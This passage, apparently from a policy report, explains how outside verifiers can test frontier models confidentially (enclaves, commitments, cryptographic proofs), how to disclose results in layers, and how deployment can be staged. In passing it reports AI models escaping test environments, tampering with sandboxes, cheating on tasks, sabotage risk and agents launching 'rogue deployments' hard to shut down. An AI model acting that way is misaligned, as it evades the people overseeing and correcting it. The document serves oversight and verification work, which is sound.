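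The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the time. The participants spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it.

Google and its partners came to much the same view in 2026, identifying legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle and the extra computation as a small one. They put the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 work on the H100, not from the Gemini test. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says newer chips run at up to 98% of normal speed. NVIDIA sells the chips, and "up to" describes the best case. Even so, a slowdown of 5% or 10% would hardly matter to a verifier who otherwise couldn't test at all.

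### What AVERI had to take on trust

AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. The plan was for Gemini to run entirely on functions from public libraries, which would have made the check against the agreed list possible. Rewriting the model's software to do this was too much work, so some of Google's private functions remained. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. For those functions, AVERI relied on Google's good faith and the enclave's other barriers, which is a weaker guarantee than the design was meant to provide.

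Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Enclaves can protect a customer from a dishonest cloud company, but a customer who relies on that company to verify the attestation gives up some of that protection.

The 2024 trial was better arranged in this respect. It ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the attestation, so the developer wasn't vouching for itself. A future test of Gemini could do the same, though Google would have to let its weights run on a rival's computers. An easier change would be to have the verifier, or a third party it trusts, check the chip makers' signatures directly.

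The single chip is also a limitation, because Trask and colleagues expect frontier models, which are growing beyond trillions of parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), to need many machines with encrypted links between them. NVIDIA says its newer hardware supports protected computing across up to eight chips, which helps but may not be enough for the largest models. The 2024 team also warned that larger clusters create new leaks. Someone who can't read the messages between chips may still learn about a model from the timing of those messages.

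The hardware is also a weak point, because attackers who steal a chip's private key can sign false statements that look genuine. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) makes this point about a system that releases weights only to machines with a valid attestation, and notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* expresses doubt that this kind of confidentiality would hold against every state-level attacker. That risk may be acceptable to a verifier mainly worried about careless logging at a large company, but one holding classified questions would need to be more cautious.

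### Commitments

Several cryptographic methods can check a claim with less trust in hardware. The one that takes the least computation is a commitment, which fixes a statement so that nobody can change it later.

Suppose a developer computes a hash of its model's weights on Monday and gives it to a verifier. The hash is 64 characters long in a common format and reveals practically nothing about the weights. On Friday the verifier tests a model inside an enclave, and the enclave computes the hash of the weights it received. If the two hashes match, the developer didn't switch models during the week.

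The verifier can commit to its questions too, which prevents it from replacing them after seeing the results. A hash alone doesn't hide a short secret such as a multiple-choice answer, because anyone can hash the letters A to D and see which one matches. The verifier can prevent this by appending a long random number to the answer before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until it reveals the answer.

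Secrecy alone doesn't stop a developer from putting many versions of a model through a double-blind test and reporting only the one that looked safest. Meta did something similar before it released Llama 4, testing 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and publishing the best result. If a dangerous model had a 5% chance of looking acceptable by luck, 27 independent attempts would give a 75% chance that it looked acceptable at least once. An overseer can prevent this by requiring the developer to commit to one version beforehand and by keeping a record of every attempt.

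### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

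The developer would prove a statement such as "the model whose weights have this published hash scores 83 on these 100 questions when the agreed program marks its answers". The verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

But the developer has to run the model to make the proof, so it has to see the questions. If it commits to the weights before the verifier reveals the questions, it can't have trained that model on them. After that the questions are no longer secret, and the verifier needs new ones for the next model. This would suit a topic where new questions are easy to produce, but it would be a poor use of a biology test that took experts months to write.

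### Multi-party computation

Multi-party computation can protect the questions and the weights without an enclave. The participants split their secrets into random pieces and calculate with the pieces.

Suppose three verifiers have each counted a model's dangerous answers on their own private tests, and want to know the total without revealing their counts. The counts are 4, 7 and 1. Each verifier splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two verifiers.

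| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 10 | −9 | 3 | 4 |
| Verifier B | −2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Verifier C | 6 | −8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | 14 | −12 | 10 | 12 |

Each verifier adds up the pieces in its column and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 12, the right total. In practice, the random numbers come from a very large range, so no one can learn anything about the count from a single piece.

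A developer and a verifier could split the model's weights and the test questions in the same way and run the whole model on the pieces. Addition is easy, as the example shows, but multiplication requires the participants to exchange extra messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token it generates. The weights and questions also stay secret only if the participants don't pool their pieces.

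### Choosing between the methods

The main argument against using zero-knowledge proofs or multi-party computation on a large model is the amount of extra computation they require. A model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, performs roughly two billion arithmetic operations per token. A test with 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern AI chip can finish in under a minute if it works on many answers at once. If a proof took 10,000 times as much computation as the test itself (a round number chosen for illustration), that minute would become about a week, whereas an enclave's 5% overhead would add only a few seconds. Frontier models are far larger and agent tasks run for much longer, so proofs for them would take longer still.

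| Method | Does the developer see the questions? | Does the verifier see the weights? | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online interface | Yes | No | The developer's promise not to keep or misuse the questions |
| Trusted laboratory | No | No | The laboratory |
| Secure enclave | No | No | The chip makers, the cloud company and whoever checks the attestation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
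| Multi-party computation | No | No | That the participants follow the rules and don't pool their pieces |

These methods can be combined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists enclaves, multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs among the techniques behind OpenMined's software. For a large model today, the most sensible combination is probably to run the test in an enclave and use a commitment to identify the weights. A zero-knowledge proof might be worth the extra computation for a small, decisive calculation, such as showing that the published score follows from the secret marks.

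None of these methods improves the test itself. If the questions are too easy, the score will be misleading even if an enclave keeps them perfectly secret. Cryptography also can't show that the verifier's elicitation brought out the model's full ability, and the developer still has to supply a version of the model with its safeguards off.

However, enclaves might make it easier to negotiate better elicitation. A developer may be more willing to let the verifier train the model further on its own data, or see the probability of each word, if nothing but an agreed summary can leave the sealed machine. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclave computing, has worked on such "grey-box" tests of frontier weights with Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The two sides would have to limit the summary carefully so that the word probabilities don't reveal the model's design.

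### Is the tested model the one in use?

A double-blind test shows what one set of weights did in one sealed machine. The developer might then sell access to a different model, by mistake or on purpose. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed running both the audit and the public service in trusted hardware, and built a prototype (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). Users could then check that the model they were using was the one that passed the audit. They would still have to trust the makers of the hardware.

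Such a check would require developers to run their public services with attestation, which some have begun to explore. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing "private inference", in which an enclave handles a customer's prompts. Such a service produces a certificate for the code it is running, and public logs can preserve the certificates. An auditor could later use the logs to find out what ran on a particular day, which would help an overseer check a developer's claim that it had never released an untested version.

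Miller also describes a test of early providers, in which researchers planted fake secrets in prompts sent to various AI services and watched whether anyone tried to use them. Afterwards OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many providers, disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. If someone uses a fake secret, it shows that they obtained the prompt, but not whether they broke an enclave or found the prompt elsewhere along the way. In either case a verifier's question would have leaked, so its whole route needs checking.

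Comparing hashes can show that two sets of weights are identical, but not that they are similar. If a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, the hash changes completely, even though the model's abilities may hardly change. New tools can also make unchanged weights more dangerous, so the commitment should cover the software and tools around the model too. Even then, it covers only the machines the overseer knows about, and a developer could be running an untested model elsewhere for its own staff.

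### Long agent tasks

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists cybersecurity among the areas where double-blind tests would be particularly valuable. It is also one of the harder areas to test this way, because a model attacking AISI's mock corporate network has to use hacking tools on many simulated machines, whereas the Gemini test consisted of prompts and written responses.

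The verifier could put the whole mock network inside the protected cluster, which would keep the network's design secret from the developer. But an agent writes and runs its own commands during the test, so neither side can approve them in advance. The parties would have to rely on the simulation's containment to keep everything inside. Models from several developers escaped from test environments in 2026, so that containment would also need rigorous testing.

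Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model running in an enclave tampered with its test software or its sandbox (the closed environment around it), the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This may be optimistic, because the attestation they describe measures each layer of software as it loads. Catching a later change would probably take additional monitoring.

Somebody also has to read the transcripts. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating, which it could spot only by examining individual attempts. A verifier who receives only a score from the enclave cannot detect such a problem. Releasing the full transcripts may reveal both the verifier's tasks and the model's raw reasoning, which developers often treat as secret. The verifier's staff could instead read the transcripts on the developer's premises, but this last step would again depend on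 guards and contracts.

### Biology tests that experts judge

Written biology tests fit this method better. AVERI's staff graded Gemini's responses themselves, so the method doesn't require automatic marking. Specialists could do the same with answers about pathogens, as long as the agreement requires that the responses go to them and not to the developer. A zero-knowledge proof would be less suitable, because it can verify the model's calculations but not an expert's opinion of the answer.

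In principle, an enclave could support a trial in which novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory with a model's help. It would act as a private chat service, so the developer would never see what the participants asked. However, the enclave would have to stay available for all eight weeks, and whoever hosts it can switch it off. The developer would also be unable to notice a participant misusing a model with its safeguards turned off, so the verifier would have to monitor for this instead.

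Enclaves also don't make a dangerous answer safe. If the model produces a workable route to a pathogen, the enclave hides it from the cloud company and the developer, but the verifier still sees it.

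## What to publish, what to tell officials and what to withhold

After a biological test, a verifier holds a conclusion, many transcripts and possibly some answers that would help someone make a weapon. An enclave can hide the transcripts from the developer and the cloud company during the test, but someone still has to decide who reads what afterwards.

The usual approach is layered disclosure, which gives different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted officials and to the developer. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 accepted this principle. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes their promise to be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more sensitive information with trusted actors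 such as their home governments. In Belfield's example, a company could say publicly that the computer security protecting a training run meets its commitments, and tell only its government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached.

### Three audiences

The most direct guidance for verifiers is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is part of that government department. It represents one institute's view. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists it among the posts that individual members of the international network wrote alongside the network's joint document.

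The Canadian institute starts from maximum transparency and wants evaluators to think deliberately about anything they hold back. For a threshold check, its advice could become the following procedure:

1. The verifier writes a complete report that only its own team can read.
2. It copies the public minimum into a second document: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest.
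3. For each remaining item, it asks who could do harm with the information and who can't do their job without it. Officials receive sensitive material under controls. The developer receives detailed findings, including weaknesses that it has to fix.
4. It puts a harmless substitute in place of each item it has removed from the public version.
5. Somebody who didn't write the public version tries to work out the missing details from it, using earlier reports as well.

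The three versions differ in which details they include, as well as how many. The developer needs to know how the verifier got past a filter but shouldn't see the unpublished test questions. Officials may need to see the questions but usually don't need to know the developer's training method.

The industry has its own scheme for biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). Its middle tier, for "trusted networks", includes other AI developers and key vendors as well as governments and researchers. That tier may suit a test method, but a developer is unlikely to want its trade secrets shared there. The most private tier covers training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model. Evaluators may share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set delay such as 12 months. The Forum called the tiers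 preliminary in March 2025, and its *Publications* page listed no later version at the end of July 2026.

### What can stand in for a secret

A blank space tells a reader very little, and in most cases the verifier can offer something better.

| Kind of detail | What the public can have instead | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | The type of task, and a specialist's signed opinion on whether the model's answer would have worked | Any chance to disagree with the specialist |
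| Test items | How the authors wrote and checked the questions, how many there are, and one redacted or synthetic example | Assurance that the other questions are as good |
| Trade secrets | A range, or a statement that the verifier saw the figure and what it concluded | The figure itself |
| Security information | How serious the weakness is and when the developer fixed it | The ability to test the fix |
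| Classified facts | The agency's conclusion, or a summary written for people without clearance | Nearly all of the evidence |

A verifier can easily write a synthetic example that makes the test look harder or more relevant than it is, so the verifier should say how the example compares with the real questions.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, show how much readers can learn from a redacted question. Their invented example asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the trait and the genetic change, along with about 600 words of the model's protocol. Readers can still see that the question requires step-by-step procedures, assumes a high-containment laboratory and is of about average difficulty for the test.

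### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

STREAM is a checklist of 28 items that a report on a chemical or biological test should contain. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The items include the exact model version, the safeguards in force during the test, how graders marked the answers, how well human experts performed, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

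The most useful item for a threshold check covers which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before running the test. In one of the paper's examples, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence against expert-level ability, because science graduates without specialist training score 60%. A higher score is only weak evidence of expert-level ability and calls for more testing.

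STREAM also sensibly lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and the report includes that party's statement about it. But the checklist assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it thoroughly. The first version covers only question-and-answer tests, so a trial with human novices would need additional items.

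Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers had helped to write the standard, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. Of the 23 relevant criteria, 16 were satisfied fully or in part by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing the elicitation, and saying what evidence would disprove the conclusion. A redacted sample question would reveal very little, so secrecy is unlikely to explain its absence.

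### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for an invented model, Tern-4, and its results are also invented. It uses the earlier claim about novices and a harmless laboratory procedure. "Officials" means named people in a government body with secure storage. "Withheld" means that neither the public nor officials routinely receive the item.

| Field | Entry | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
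| Claim | With safeguards off and web search on, Tern-4 raises the share of untrained science graduates who complete the stand-in procedure in eight weeks by less than 15 percentage points, compared with search engines and textbooks | Public | The conclusion means little without it |
| Model | Fingerprints of the released weights and of the safeguards-off weights | Public | Officials can check that the certificate covers the model in use |
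| Conclusion | Ruled out under these conditions (the alternatives are "crossed" and "cannot rule out") | Public | Every overseer needs it |
| Trial result | 11 of 80 people succeeded with the model and 8 of 80 without it. The rise is about 4 points, with an upper limit of about 12 | Public | Anyone can check the statistics, and the counts don't help an attacker |
| Written test | 120 private questions on laboratory problems; score between 40 and 70 out of 100 | Public | A range is enough for supporting evidence |
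| Exact score, and scores by topic | 58 overall, with a breakdown | Officials | The breakdown shows where the model is most useful to an attacker |
| Sample question | One typical question, with the organism and technique blacked out | Public | Readers can judge the difficulty |
| Stand-in procedure | Full protocol | Officials | The choice of steps shows which ones experts consider hardest |
| Elicitation effort | Six specialists, five weeks, further training of the model | Public | Weak effort would undermine the conclusion |
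| Elicitation methods | Prompts, tools and training examples | Officials | They would help an attacker get more out of a model |
| Test questions and answers | Held by the verifier | Withheld | A developer could train on them |
| Hazardous model outputs | Two answers; a biologist's signed opinion replaces them | Withheld | Every extra copy adds risk |
| Training method | Seen by the verifier on the developer's premises | Withheld | It is a trade secret and didn't affect the conclusion |
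| Limits and interests | The developer refused one request, for an index of the training data. A pooled fund paid a fixed fee | Public | Readers can judge the verifier's position |
| Redactions | The developer requested two cuts. Neither affected the conclusion | Public | Readers know that something is missing |
| Expiry | Six months after signature, or on further training or new tools | Public | An old result may no longer apply |

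The public version should list the restricted fields by name, along with who holds their contents. It should also include the verifier's signature, so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed.

Some of these choices are debatable. Other scientists would need the stand-in procedure to repeat the trial, and if it were routine laboratory work, the verifier could probably publish it. Many experts at the Frontier Model Forum wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, but there was no consensus, so the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent on elicitation or general principles such as the use of tools.

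The right classification can also depend on the result. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model *lacks* an ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and the evidence is less likely to be dangerous. If Tern-4 had crossed the threshold, the verifier might publish the conclusion and move the sample question and trial details to the officials' version.

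If verifiers publish sample questions only for models that pass, readers can infer the result from a missing sample question. That does no harm when the certificate lists the result as "crossed", but it would reveal a conclusion that verifiers had decided to keep secret.

### The least that lets an overseer act

According to UK AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to ask what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. The same questions work well for deciding what to disclose. Each reader's version can leave out details that couldn't change that reader's next step.

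Suppose a rule already bars companies from releasing a model without a current "ruled out" certificate. The official who applies the rule needs only two lines of information, none of it biological: which model and claim the verifier tested, the conclusion, the expiry date and who signed.

An official with discretion needs more than the conclusion. If the conclusion is "cannot rule out", the official might block the release, allow it for a small group of customers or order another test. To choose sensibly, the official needs the trial result, the reason for the uncertainty and some idea of which safeguards would help. If the case goes to court, a judge may need to examine the evidence in a closed hearing.

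Overseers can manage with less information if they agree on the consequences beforehand, but then somebody has to trust the verifier almost completely. A two-line certificate from a careless verifier looks exactly like one from a good verifier, so the public version of the specimen includes the trial result, the effort and the refused request.

### How harmless answers add up

Suppose a model scores 71.6 out of 100 on a private test, and the verifier won't publish the score but will say whether it reached a particular cut-off. Someone who chooses the cut-offs can find the score quickly by halving the remaining range each time, even though each answer seems harmless.

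| Question | Answer | Score must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50? | Yes | 50 and 100 |
| At least 75? | No | 50 and 75 |
| At least 62? | Yes | 62 and 75 |
| At least 68? | Yes | 68 and 75 |
| At least 71? | Yes | 71 and 75 |
| At least 73? | No | 71 and 73 |
| At least 72? | No | 71 and 72 |

Seven yes-or-no answers are always enough to identify one of the range's 100 one-point intervals, because they can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. A journalist, an insurer and two investors could each ask one or two of the questions and combine the answers.

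Exact scores can be dangerous to publish. A thief could use scores by topic to choose which model to steal, and a developer could compare scores across versions to see which training changes affect the result. The developer could then train a model towards a low score without ever seeing a question.

Refusing to answer can leak information too. METR (2026), describing how it protects confidential information, warns its staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something. If they denied having access whenever they lacked it and declined to comment whenever they had it, declining would reveal that they had it. Giving the same reply in both cases avoids this. METR also gives each unreleased model a random animal codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

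Several remedies help against the halving trick:

- The parties agree on the questions before the test, and the verifier gives everyone the same answers. An official with an unforeseen question can ask privately.
- The verifier publishes coarse bands with fixed boundaries, such as below 40, 40 to 70, and above 70. Asking again reveals nothing new. A reader would know only that the score of 71.6 was above 70.
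- The verifier limits the number of answers about each model version and keeps a record of them. Two yes-or-no answers can't reliably narrow the score to a range of less than 25 points.

The score bands must stay the same over time and between verifiers. If one verifier reported a score in a band starting at 70, and a second reported the same score in a band from 35 to 75, a reader with both reports would know it was between 70 and 75. If the score determines whether the model has crossed the threshold, one boundary must also fall exactly at the pass mark, or the overseer won't know from the band what to do.

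Publishing a band instead of an exact score loses less information than it seems to, because test scores are uncertain anyway. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its performance on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a band 15 points wide would hide little about its real ability. If the verifier publishes an exact score, it should include the interval.

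### METR's report on four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the largest published trial of layered reporting. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. A verifier checking a biological or cyber threshold would face the same problem of reporting on secret evidence, though METR's trial tested neither.

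Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning text, and shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft for notice, not approval, a week before publication and made small changes for accuracy or to add information.

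METR states at the top of the public report that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This statement covers all four companies.

METR explains in a footnote what the statement leaves out. A company could have withdrawn silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without mention. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says it made some of these choices because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

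### What a redaction statement can and cannot repair

The footnote makes METR's report more useful without restoring any of the missing facts. Readers now know that the errors probably favour the companies and that the report is a poor guide to which company is safest. They can still give some weight to the main conclusion, because METR says it stands by that conclusion and because its reputation would suffer if a removed fact turned out to contradict it.

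More precise statements restore more trust. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted versions of a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the cuts by four tests:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
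- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report

METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could trust that the unmarked passages were complete. METR also asked for a summary of one cut passage, which explained how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between successive models. The final version said that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective computing power, but left out the figure.

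Even a rough list of what a report leaves out is better than none. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed in an online comment what had been cut from another report, on an OpenAI model. The cuts included details of a questionnaire, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He said that none of them affected the conclusions. Readers can at least see that the list contains no test results.

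A redaction statement doesn't cover evidence that was never in the report. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions to the review. That is accurate, but much of the evidence was already non-public. Anthropic's report contained only a summary of the survey, and METR did not examine whether leaving out the rest was appropriate.

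A better statement would also list the evidence the verifier saw but the report left out, and the evidence the verifier requested but didn't get. It still couldn't cover records the developer kept and never mentioned, or a participant that left silently. It would also depend on the verifier's opinion of what is "important". An official who reads the full version could check that opinion, which is a good reason to give at least one overseer outside the company an uncut copy.

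### The classified route

When a threshold concerns nuclear weapons, even the test questions may be classified. The strictest solution is for officials to test the model in a secure facility and tell the company only whether the model crossed the threshold. This keeps the company's weights and training methods from the public and the government's secrets from the company, and neither publishes the evidence.

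The best-known example is looser than that. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. In November 2024, the Indian news site Firstpost noted that the company had disclosed no findings.

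According to Anthropic, after a year of tests the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, which labels conversations automatically.

Checking the filter raised the secrecy problem again, because the agency couldn't reveal classified facts and Anthropic wouldn't hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the filter and sent the results to the agency. Officials checked whether the filter had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic adjusted it. The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

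Real conversations were harder to classify. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the filter flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, then identified these as harmless. Artificial examples let both sides keep their secrets, but they tend to leave out ambiguous cases that their writers didn't anticipate.

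A developer told only that its model crossed a threshold doesn't know what to fix and can't point out a mistake in the test. As a compromise, the agency's list suggests that officials could write a second, less sensitive account of the problem for the people who have to solve it. The public would still have to take the agency's word. A second team with security clearance, from a different agency or an allied country, could repeat the test and sign its own conclusion without releasing anything.

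### How much openness is worth the risk

Outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's report on its 2026 models, because those results depend on the company's own testing systems and methods, which outsiders can't see. The Norwegian research institute Simula makes this complaint in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Disclosing how a test was run can reveal that its result is misleading. In OpenAI's report, o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI also reported that each question had a single correct answer to choose. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format that requires the model to find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran the test that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format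 may have hit a ceiling, which hid the improvement. Readers could see the difference in format only because OpenAI had reported it.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey also caught an error, because METR had access to private details and was free to write about them. Publication had little to do with it. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but it disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate.

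The arguments for secrecy are strongest for test questions and dangerous answers. ISED warns that holding back only a few questions doesn't help much, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training material. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of attention hazards, in which a report gives malicious people an idea they might not have had. That argument seems weaker for well-known thresholds, such as help with biological weapons, because developers already announce that they test for them.

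A verifier can probably get most of the benefit of openness by publishing its methods, sample sizes, pass marks and results, and avoid most of the danger by withholding questions, answers and attack techniques. This is harder when the method itself is dangerous, as with a new way of training a model to reveal hidden biological knowledge. The verifier could then publish only a general description, and would have to let a second qualified team repeat the work in private.

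Once a verifier has replaced a set of harmless but confidential questions, it can publish the old set and the exact scores. Outsiders could then check whether the questions were good and whether the verifier's past certificates deserved their trust.

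## Permitting deployment in stages

An overseer can use a verified result to decide how widely a developer may deploy a model. In staged deployment, the developer expands the model's use in steps and must meet a condition before each one. A mistake at an early stage then affects fewer people, and the developer has a chance to correct it before going further.

### The stages and their conditions

OpenAI itself approved every stage of Astra's release in 2026. Under the division suggested in the table, a public body would instead decide on the widest releases.

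| Stage | Condition that a verifier could confirm | Who could grant permission | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, once the model uses tools | The training environment has no route to outside systems, and monitors cover every run | The developer's head of security | Stop the run and lock the saved versions |
| Internal deployment | Somebody tested this exact version before staff used it, and the monitors catch planted sabotage | The board's safety committee, after telling a government institute | Withdraw staff access and review the model's work |
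| Selected testers | The testers match a named list, and the developer logs what they do | The developer | Close the accounts |
| Vetted customers | A random sample of approved customers meets the written entry rules | The developer | Block accounts or remove the riskiest functions |
| General release | A current certificate covers this version, and the safeguards withstand an agreed amount of attack | The board or a licensing body | Restrict or withdraw the service |
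| Open weights, which anyone can download | The model stays below the threshold with safeguards off, even after specialists train it further | A licensing body | Impossible |

Undoing a stage stops future use, but it doesn't reverse what people have already done with the model. A customer who loses access keeps any exploit the model wrote. A developer that withdraws a model from its own staff still has model-written code in its systems.

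Withdrawing a model is also an extreme measure, and *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes several milder ones. A developer can block particular users, limit how often they use the model, remove functions or forbid certain uses. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users discover that their AI agents can now work without interruption. Some of those agents are then used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had listed in advance, such as emergency services, and raises it again some months later.

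Developers are reluctant to restrict a model that customers depend on. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to plan substitutes for critical services and to reserve the right to restrict access in their customer contracts. A verifier could check both and run a drill to measure how long the developer takes to cut off every account.

Staged deployment doesn't work for open weights, because the developer can't restrict or withdraw copies on other people's computers. The test before release therefore has to be stricter. The model should also be well below the threshold on the day of release, because a clean result stops being valid when somebody finds a better way to use the model, and the weights will still be available then. Theft of the weights at any stage would have much the same effect as publishing them.

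### GPT-6 Astra from August to September 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing the model.

According to OpenAI, a large training run for future versions of Astra restarted on 28 August under new security requirements. The company designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to a limited set of organisations two days later. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access "over the coming days". Only a small group of testers would have the most advanced cyber functions at first, followed by defenders in a vetted programme called Daybreak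 Blue.

Astra was at two stages of deployment at once. It was in general release for most purposes, but only selected testers could use it for advanced cyber work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that some of the evidence for these decisions came from outside the company.

| Decision | Main evidence | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: Critical not ruled out | Early tests and expert opinion | OpenAI |
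| 28 August: large training run restarts | New security requirements | OpenAI |
| 1 September: Astra is at Critical | Attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, plus other cyber tests | OpenAI for the decisive attacks; Irregular, a security company, for some other tests |
| 1 September: safeguards are sufficient | Refusals, filters, monitoring and attempts to defeat them | Mostly OpenAI, with some outside attempts to defeat the safeguards |
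| 3 September: release begins | Tests of alignment, monitoring and biology, among others | UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio each tested part |
| 3 September: a small group gets advanced cyber functions | OpenAI's selection of testers | OpenAI |

In the decisive tests, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

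Irregular's results were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since OpenAI's definition of Critical requires hardened targets, a reader with only Irregular's results couldn't have concluded that Astra met it.

There is less reason to doubt OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical than its claim that the safeguards were sufficient. The designation obliged the company to take expensive precautions, although it may also have been good advertising. OpenAI could start selling Astra once its leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, a decision they based partly on an internal Safeguards Report that the public can read only in summary.

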